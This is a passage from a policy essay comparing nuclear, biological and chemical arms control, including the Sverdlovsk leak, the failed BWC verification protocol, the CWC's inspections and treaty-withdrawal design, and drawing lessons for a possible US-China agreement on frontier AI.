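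In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980, but it couldn't prove this. Some scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

He could investigate only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979, when the wind was blowing from the laboratory towards the south-east of the city. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. The team identified 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

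One of the largest known accidents with a biological weapon remained in dispute for 13 years. The scale of the programme emerged only because people who worked in it left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before any Western team had seen inside Russia's military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

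The convention took effect in 1975, and 14 years passed before the West had a witness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that can cheat for 14 years before anyone punishes it will comply only if it values each year at least 95% as much as the one before, and few governments are that patient. Even quick detection might not have been enough to secure compliance, because the natural punishment was for the United States to resume its own programme, which it did not want to do.

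Without inspections, Moscow also couldn't confirm that the Americans had stopped. Some Soviet officials thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had added to this suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the FBI's deception helped persuade the Soviet Union to break the treaty while the United States was complying with it.

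Sceptics of AI agreements often cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, the best example of a sham agreement that only one side kept. It is less clear how much harm the agreement itself did. The Soviet Union had biological weapons before the 1972 treaty and would be unlikely to have given them up without it. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, so the treaty did not make it give up anything more. The same deception would do far more harm to a country that had stopped work on something it valued, and many American officials see frontier AI that way.

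### Whether the ban restrained anyone else

Guthrie is well aware of the Biological Weapons Convention's weaknesses but thinks it was partly a success. Biological weapons spread less over the past half-century than many people had feared, and he gives the convention a major share of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The convention now has 189 members, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons, although several claim a right to nuclear ones.

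Even the violators behaved as though the ban mattered. The Soviet Union spent heavily on hiding its programme. A government that has to hide a weapon can't show it to deter an enemy, and will find it hard to train ordinary soldiers to use it.

But most governments may have stayed away from biological weapons for the same reason Nixon gave them up. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, from September 2026, describes them as potentially devastating and cheap, but unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. If these drawbacks make them unattractive enough, the convention gets credit for restraint that would have happened without it. The convention didn't deter the governments that did want them. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991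 Gulf War.

The convention probably had the most influence on countries that were undecided. A scientist or general who proposed a biological weapon had to persuade colleagues to break the law to build a weapon of doubtful use. The convention also made Nixon's decision hard for later presidents to reverse. These effects are real, but nobody can measure them because governments don't announce the programmes they decide not to start.

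### The attempt to add inspections

From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were supposed to send each other yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For a long time, most did not. In 1991, they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verifying compliance with the convention was scientifically and technically feasible.

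VEREX examined 21 possible measures, such as reading scientific publications, interviewing staff and taking samples. The experts assessed how well each would distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect research and industry. In 1993 they concluded that no measure would be enough by itself but that some combinations could be useful.

Combining inspection methods can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that inspectors could visit 5,000 innocent sites and five secret weapons sites, and that a visit makes them suspicious of 90% of the weapons sites and 2% of the innocent ones. They will suspect 100 innocent sites and four or five weapons sites, so only about 4% of their suspicions will be right. If they then check the suspicious sites by a second method with the same error rates, about two innocent sites and four weapons sites will fail both tests, so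 about two-thirds of the remaining suspicions will be right. This works only if the second method makes different mistakes from the first. A vaccine plant that looks suspicious to a visitor because of its large tanks will also look suspicious in a satellite photograph of the tanks.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked these ideas into a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Members would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and a member could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes would help. In December it tried to end the negotiations formally.

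American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, because a government that wanted biological weapons would make them at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before the visitors arrived. The Pentagon had recently shown how easy it might be to build a secret plant. In 1999 and 2000, one of its agencies built a small working germ plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, and the purchases raised no alarm.

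Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A biotechnology firm's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry out on a swab. Military officials worried that inspectors would learn which diseases the country couldn't defend itself against. Some defensive work was also embarrassing. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs, to see how well it worked. The CIA considered this defensive, but an inspector from another country might have called it a violation.

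Supporters of the draft, including most of America's European allies, replied that inspections could be worthwhile even if they missed some cheating. A government with a secret weapons laboratory would have to keep its declarations, staff records and purchases consistent with a false story for years, and each visit would be another chance to slip up. The draft also let the hosts limit what inspectors saw, to protect companies' secrets.

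This last reply helped the companies but weakened the inspections. A host who is allowed to cover a fermenter to protect a trade secret can also cover it to hide anthrax. Critics could therefore call the protocol both too weak and too intrusive without contradicting themselves. Coe and Vaynman found this same conflict between openness and security in arms control generally.

The best evidence that inspectors can find a biological weapons programme comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories raise bacteria, in one year. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Inspectors couldn't find about 17 tonnes of the medium, and when they pressed the point in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. They had caught Iraq by accounting for materials, much as nuclear inspectors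 would. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the inspectors could go almost anywhere and ask suppliers abroad for their sales records. They needed four years even with these powers, which no treaty organisation would have had in Russia or the United States.

The American refusal in 2001 stopped work on verification for two decades, but the United States wasn't the only obstacle. Several other governments disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal spared them from having to say whether they would have signed. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that some specialists increasingly think dual use may make true verification impossible.

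### How chemical weapons got inspectors

When governments split the talks on biological and chemical weapons in 1971, they promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but they did not agree on a treaty until 1992. Serious talks began in Geneva around 1980 and made slow progress until Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987. Meanwhile Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, killing up to 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in 1988. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

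| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Main negotiation | Under three years | About twelve years |
| Declarations | Yearly reports that many members skip | Compulsory, for weapons and relevant industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories |
| Inspection on demand | None | Any site, at short notice |
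| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspections. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Nerve agents with almost no civilian use are on the strictest list, and chemicals that factories make in bulk are on the loosest. Members declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors visit a selection of them each year. Inspectors have also watched members destroy their chemical weapons.

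A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site on its territory. The organisation's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected member may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

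The chemical industry mostly supported the treaty. In the United States its main trade association advised the negotiators, helped with trial inspections and lobbied the Senate for ratification. Western firms had supplied some of the materials for Iraq's poison gas, and companies didn't want the public to associate them with such weapons. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, and the industry estimated that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

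Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Both were late mostly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive.

Inspection hasn't prevented all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. Investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine, including in a 2018 attack in Douma that killed 43 people. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said there might be more than 100 sites it had never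 known about.

Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia's declared stock was gone. Five months later, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The organisation confirmed what the poison was, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. So members of the chemical treaty learn about violations much sooner than the West learned about Biopreparat, but they have not found a way to punish Russia or a violator it protects.

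### Which differences mattered

The obvious explanation for the different outcomes is physical. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, and must make it from particular ingredients that inspectors can trace. Germs multiply, so a missing gram may matter as much as a missing tonne, and a violator can destroy the germs to remove the evidence and grow them again later.

Some chemicals are as hard to control as germs, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Syria's bombs often contained chlorine, which people everywhere use to clean water. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample. Lewis counts the factory as a suspected biological weapons site, but American officials said at the time that the sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. They had mistaken an ordinary medicine factory for a weapons plant.

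Large stockpiles also helped the chemical negotiators, which counts against the view that it is always best to act before weapons exist. The superpowers had weapons to declare, count and destroy, and each could see that the other was making a real concession. By 1990 the United States wanted to get rid of its ageing chemical weapons anyway. The United States had no biological weapons left to trade for inspections, and Russia said it had none either.

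The order of events may also have mattered. Once governments had banned biological weapons without inspections, adding inspections could only burden the members that were keeping the ban. The chemical negotiators held out for a treaty with both a ban and inspections. Advocates of waiting for verification could cite that treaty as a success, but it took 20 years longer, and Iraq gassed thousands of people in that time.

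Physical differences would have made inspections less reliable for biology, but industry and timing better explain why the United States refused even to keep talking in 2001. American drug companies had no export trade to lose by opposing the protocol, and the draft reached a new administration that distrusted arms control treaties generally. The Senate had only narrowly approved the chemical treaty in 1997, after more than four years of delay, by 74 votes to 26 when it needed 67. If the chemical talks had ended in 2001, that treaty might have failed as well.

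Trained AI models resemble germs because they are easy to copy and companies guard them as drug firms guard their strains. The large data centres that train them are more like chemical plants.

### The biological convention in 2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda. They set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group was also to plan two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and the other to help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes.

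Members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but didn't. By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events, up from about 60% in early February. That figure overstates how close they were to success. The chairman had warned in February that the remaining parts might be the hardest, and no government is bound by any paragraph until all governments accept the whole report.

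Some of the hardest disputes had little to do with weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over transfer controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. Members also still disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding. The United States wanted verification to cover only the central bans, while other countries wanted it to cover the promise of technical help too.

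The working group operates by consensus, so every member has a veto. Russia and Iran raised the most persistent objections to the overall package, but the United States also held out alone on several points in August. Lewis thinks more participants make a meaningful agreement less likely, so he would keep talks about AI and biological weapons out of the United Nations. The working group's record supports his view, although a deal among a few great powers would leave out most of the countries where somebody could make a biological weapon.

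Even if the group succeeded completely, there would be no inspectors, because delegates had agreed only that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to get, while the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

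In September 2025 Trump offered an apparent solution, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

No plan followed. Washington published no details and gave the working group no paper, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account by a long-time observer of the convention. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The first question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen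 DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but didn't connect it to AI.

Fluegel had urged members to treat Trump's remark as a political opening rather than criticize the technology. This was sensible advice, since chances to interest an American president in the convention are rare. But by August 2026 American delegates were questioning the draft's references to "legally-binding" measures, so the opening doesn't seem to have led to much.

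AI might help the convention by comparing thousands of declarations, publications and purchases. It could flag, for instance, a country buying far more growth medium than its hospitals need. But it can't provide access that governments refuse to give. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to, although it could build trust by helping them interpret the information they already share.

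AI companies also face the dual-use problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of people misusing its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to NTI, the company judged users' intent by looking at the pathogen involved and the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case its model Claude gave a user information because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at attenuation (weakening a pathogen). The company could read what the user had written, which is more than a treaty inspector would usually have.

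Amodei's bare minimum for an AI agreement is a promise by the United States and China not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Both countries already made that promise when they joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids developing such weapons by any means. Repeating it might still be a useful signal. NTI worries that China could start to suspect American intentions in biology if the United States tried to keep a lead in AI for itself. A new agreement would reduce that suspicion much more if it let each side check on the other, or if it covered help to terrorists, whom neither government wants to arm.

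### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms.

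*Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, and a technical report of about 300 pages by the same scientists explain the danger of mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect or digest them either. With enough food, mirror bacteria might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with no obvious way to stop them.

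They thought that making a mirror cell would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They recommended that nobody do or fund research towards that goal unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Several of them gave something up by recommending this, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

Mirror bacteria are a very favourable case for early restraint. No one has stockpiled them, no company sells them and no army has planned around them. They would have even less military appeal than the weapons Nixon gave up, because they would eventually kill the attacker's own population. The main benefits also don't require a living organism. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists wanted that work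 to continue.

Biologists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, and laboratories largely complied until the US government issued safety rules in 1976. Unlike that two-year pause, a ban on mirror life might have to last indefinitely.

It is easier to agree that a mirror-image bacterium would be dangerous than to decide where research towards one should stop. A team at Westlake University in China has made mirror-image versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. If only the bacterium is banned, a laboratory could legally do nearly all the work and then finish quickly, which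 is the problem of breakout again. If the ban also covers the ribosome, chemists lose a tool they want, and they will ask for better evidence of the danger, the most direct of which can't be obtained without making the organism.

The scientists also alerted would-be attackers to a weapon few people had thought of when they published their warning. They decided this was better than letting well-meaning colleagues gradually create one.

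Their appeal has no inspectors or penalties behind it. The Biological Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity. For now, only a few laboratories have the skills, and they depend on public funders who can turn them down. Funders will have less control as the techniques get cheaper, so governments have perhaps ten years to turn the appeal into law while they would still give up almost nothing by doing so.

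## What comparisons across many agreements show

The nuclear, biological and chemical cases each have several possible explanations, and there are too few cases to tell which causes mattered. Some researchers have therefore compared dozens of agreements.

### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest comparison is a 2022 synthesis of research on treaties between more than two countries, summarised for policymakers in Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically.

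Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. In these areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to improve results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not.

This seems discouraging for AI agreements, since oversight and transparency make up much of what people propose. But the synthesis left out agreements between two countries, so it doesn't cover any of the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and it wouldn't have covered a deal between the United States and China.

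The researchers also converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. With 100 times as much data, the same effect produces a Z-statistic about ten times as large. Trade economists can compare thousands of pairs of countries every year, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so trade treaties may look better partly because there is more data on them.

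It is also hard to find non-member countries for comparison. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of the treaties studied and was associated with more child labour. But nearly every country has joined it, so there are almost no non-members to show what would have happened without it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the ideal experiment would compare our world with one in which the treaty never existed. A treaty can work even if statistics can't detect its effect, and a companion article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, still concludes that the treaty probably made nuclear weapons harder to get and their spread easier to stop, though nobody can say by how much.

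Two other findings are more encouraging for people who want early talks. Treaties from small negotiating forums seemed to do better, and effects were larger at signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. If so, talks could do some good even if no treaty took effect. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change. Nixon, for example, gave up biological weapons more than two years before the convention.

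### Which weapons states agree to limit

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth catalogued historical attempts to control weapons, including failures, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). At a conference in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but aircraft soon made bombing too useful to give up. The same conference banned expanding bullets, and that ban has mostly held. In the Second World War, navies abandoned rules that required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it.

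Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by asking whether states want a limit and whether they can make one work. States are more likely to want one if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. A limit is more likely to work if the rule is clear, states can check each other's compliance, and few countries have to agree. They therefore favor limiting specific military uses of AI over banning military AI in general. One difficulty is that a weapon may look useless partly because states gave it up and stopped improving it.

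For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 diplomats and other specialists and examined ten treaties in detail. He found that successful treaties usually cover weapons of limited military value and follow a disaster or the threat of one. Inspections make a treaty harder to finish but more effective if negotiators finish it. Dual use seemed to be the factor most strongly linked to failure.

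If Bennett is right about military value, an agreement on frontier AI has poor prospects, because both governments think AI is extremely useful. But he chose his ten treaties partly because many states had ratified and obeyed them. If failed treaties also covered weapons of little military value and followed a disaster, those features don't explain success. His ten also leave out the 1972 limits on missile defence and the 1987 ban on a class of missiles, both of which restricted weapons that had some military value.

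His point about dual use has broader support in work he cites by Vaynman and Volpe, which compared the technologies that arms control has and hasn't covered. Only one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covers a technology that is both widespread in civilian life and hard to tell apart from its military version.

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a Swedish database of arms control agreements since 1817, whose second version came out in June 2025. Several teams spent two days working with it in April 2026. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of 128 agreements had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

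Wan and colleagues think verification needs a rare combination of trust and shared vulnerability, and that this combination disappeared along with the optimism that followed the Cold War. The count fits their explanation, but it would look much the same if the treaties of the 1990s had covered most of the weapons that governments were willing to open to inspection.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The paper found no significant link between this gap and a treaty's verification, its dispute procedures or whether it had two members or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The team concluded that domestic politics matters more, such as the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate.

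Inspections may still hurt an agreement's chances, because a government that objects strongly to them will refuse to sign and so never enter the count. The biological inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 isn't in the data as a treaty with a large gap, because nobody got the chance to sign it.

### Technologies that people left alone

People sometimes hold back from a technology even when no treaty requires it. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* lists technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Her list is good evidence that people don't always build whatever is profitable. But domestic regulators or public opinion held back most of these technologies, and few would have given a country a decisive advantage over a rival.

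Military examples exist, but it is hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. From 1957 the United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its route. It cancelled the project in 1964, largely because ballistic missiles did the job better. No treaty banned the weapon, and Russia has since tested one of its own.

Scientists have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. An earlier study by Grace, summarised by Hatz, found that he had limited or ambiguous success. A French team published its results in 1939 despite his appeal, but American physicists began withholding papers in 1940. This may have kept German scientists from learning that pure graphite would work in a reactor. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov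 noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing and wrote to Stalin in 1942 that they must be working on a bomb.

### How long negotiations take

If technologies are easier to limit before they spread, early agreements should be quicker to negotiate. The table covers nine agreements, using Bennett's dates for several. The first three limited technologies that were not yet in wide use.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Months of talks | Months from signing to force |
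|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | Dec 1959 | June 1961 | 18 | 18 |
| Outer Space Treaty (no nuclear weapons in orbit) | July 1966 | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | 6 | 9 |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Feb 1994 | Oct 1995 (adopted) | July 1998 | 20 | 33 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 58 | 2 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 33 | 35 |
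| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 154 | 51 |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 109 | 41 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 | 16 |
| New START | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 11 | 10 |

The three early agreements took 20 months or less, while the others took between nine months and nearly 13 years. This is consistent with the case for starting early, but nine hand-picked agreements can't prove it.

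The early agreements also required countries to give up less. No country had weapons in Antarctica, and the superpowers already had missiles on the ground that were more useful than bombs in orbit. The ban on blinding lasers is a better test, since a Chinese company was already marketing one in 1995. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

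The Montreal Protocol is the clearest exception. It limited chemicals used worldwide in refrigerators and spray cans, yet it took only nine months to negotiate. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding about enforcement. At first it required cutting the main chemicals only by half, which members later tightened to a phase-out. By a two-thirds vote, members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without waiting for national legislatures. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure to keep up with the technology.

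These durations depend heavily on when one starts counting. Talks on protecting the ozone layer began in 1982, and counted from then, the Montreal Protocol took more than five years. Bennett starts the chemical talks in 1984, which makes them four years shorter than the table shows. He also found that specialists had usually worked on definitions and inspection methods for years, sometimes decades, before formal talks began. New START was quick partly because its negotiators could borrow from the first START treaty.

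Politics can affect the pace of arms talks more than the type of weapon does. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that talks between Washington and Moscow often went slowly in the 1970s and sped up as the Cold War ended. START took nine years to negotiate, including more than a year when the Soviet side refused to meet.

How long an agreement takes to enter into force after signing depends partly on how many countries have to ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed three ratifications, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two, but if it were a formal treaty, the United States would need the Senate's approval to ratify it.

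### Leaving an agreement

Before any country joins an agreement, negotiators usually settle how members can leave it. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* compares this to discussing divorce before a wedding. About 70% of the agreements in one large sample allow members to withdraw.

A way out can make a government more willing to join. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 from an AI agreement if all goes well, but sees a 20% chance that a country outside it will catch up, in which case staying in would cost 60. If it can't leave, it expects to lose 4 and refuses to join:

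(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4

If it can leave early enough to cut the loss to 10, it expects to gain 6:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6

But the other members can leave too. If that makes their promises so unreliable that the agreement is worth only 2 when all goes well, the state expects to lose 0.4 and stays out. An exit clause therefore has to make leaving easy enough to reassure a nervous government, but not so easy that members can't rely on each other's promises.

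Most treaties require a country to give notice before it withdraws. During the notice period the country remains bound, and the others can respond or persuade it to stay. In March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and left the treaty.

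Finke surveyed how comparable treaties end, from naval limitation treaties to the Paris Agreement on climate. None lists conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. They deal mainly with what happens when a member wants to leave. The nuclear treaties he examined let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the member decides for itself whether they do.

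The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was stricter about withdrawal. It bound its members until the end of 1936, and a member that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice, as Japan did in 1934. Finke regards the treaty as fairly successful, although some members violated its spirit or its terms. He would even leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no country outside it had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

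He thinks every country able to develop frontier AI might well join, but he plans for a worse case in which some stay out. He therefore recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice. That is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. A longer period would give the remaining members more warning, but it would also delay a country that had good reason to leave.

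One country's withdrawal from a treaty can also lead to more withdrawals. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The day after the United States left, Russia abandoned a separate treaty on strategic weapons. Several of Bennett's interviewees thought the American decision started a spiral of withdrawals, while others saw it as part of a longer exchange. In 2025 the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning landmines because they feared a Russian attack.

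### The agreements missing from the record

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because the agreements that researchers can study aren't typical of the ones governments could have tried. This can make cooperation look either easier or harder than it is.

Suppose there are 100 possible agreements. Twenty are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and 80 are hard, with a 10% chance. Governments try 15 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones.

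| | Number | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 20 | 12.5 | 63% |
| Never attempted | 80 | 11.5 | 14% |
| All possible agreements | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The success rate among attempted agreements is 63%, which is much too optimistic an estimate for agreements nobody has tried. Counting only the successes is too pessimistic, because it suggests that governments could manage about 12 agreements when they could have had twice as many. Five of the missing agreements were easy. Advocates of trying think an AI agreement may be one of those, but the record of past treaties can't settle whether they are right.

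Researchers can reduce the problem by including failures. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that nobody signed. This is a better basis for estimating success rates than a list of treaties, but it still leaves out ideas that officials dropped before making an offer. For example, US officials never proposed to Moscow the hydrogen bomb pledge that Fermi and Rabi recommended in 1949.

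Bennett wanted to include a section on initiatives that had failed completely. His interviewees agreed there must have been plenty, but couldn't identify them precisely enough for him to study.

### How far the nuclear and biological comparisons carry over

Hatz's review of 43 works on AI and nuclear history has a selection problem. She excluded articles that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and articles that made no explicit recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is hopeless have less reason to write articles that meet these criteria.

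She reports the usual objections that AI is mostly software, that it has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it and that it changes quickly. But she argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which plans have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study the subject, but they don't help a government estimate how likely an AI agreement is. The Baruch Plan, for example, can inspire a bold proposal for AI even though Moscow rejected it.

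Lessons about how governments behave carry over best from nuclear weapons to AI. Rivals in 1946 doubted each other's promises, feared inspectors and wanted the other side to move first, and they would probably have done so with any weapon that mattered as much. The United States and China have similar reasons to act this way over AI. Lessons about inspection depend much more on physical details, such as how much uranium a bomb needs, so they have to be worked out again for chips and models.

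Everyone could see what the bomb did at Hiroshima, yet the two sides in the atomic talks were deadlocked within a year. This suggests that clear proof of the danger was only a modest advantage for nuclear control, though several authors in the review cite it as an advantage that AI lacks.

Some lessons also apply to AI companies. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because even wartime secrecy wouldn't keep rivals far enough behind to give them time for it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules. That would worry a small country more than the United States or China, since few other places have the chips and electricity to host a leading laboratory.

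Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will follow the pattern of the Biological Weapons Convention, with signed treaties and voluntary reports that nobody checks. But the United States had little interest in biological weapons when it agreed to ban them, whereas both the United States and China want military AI.

Finke thinks the risks of AI resemble those of nuclear and biological weapons, but that the cost of limiting it is more like the cost of environmental rules, because countries would give up economic growth. This makes the Montreal Protocol a useful comparison too, especially its trade restrictions and its process for tightening limits. But DuPont could expect to sell replacements for the chemicals the protocol restricted, while an AI company that agreed to stop training more capable models would have no substitute to sell and would have to rely on its existing models.

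## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

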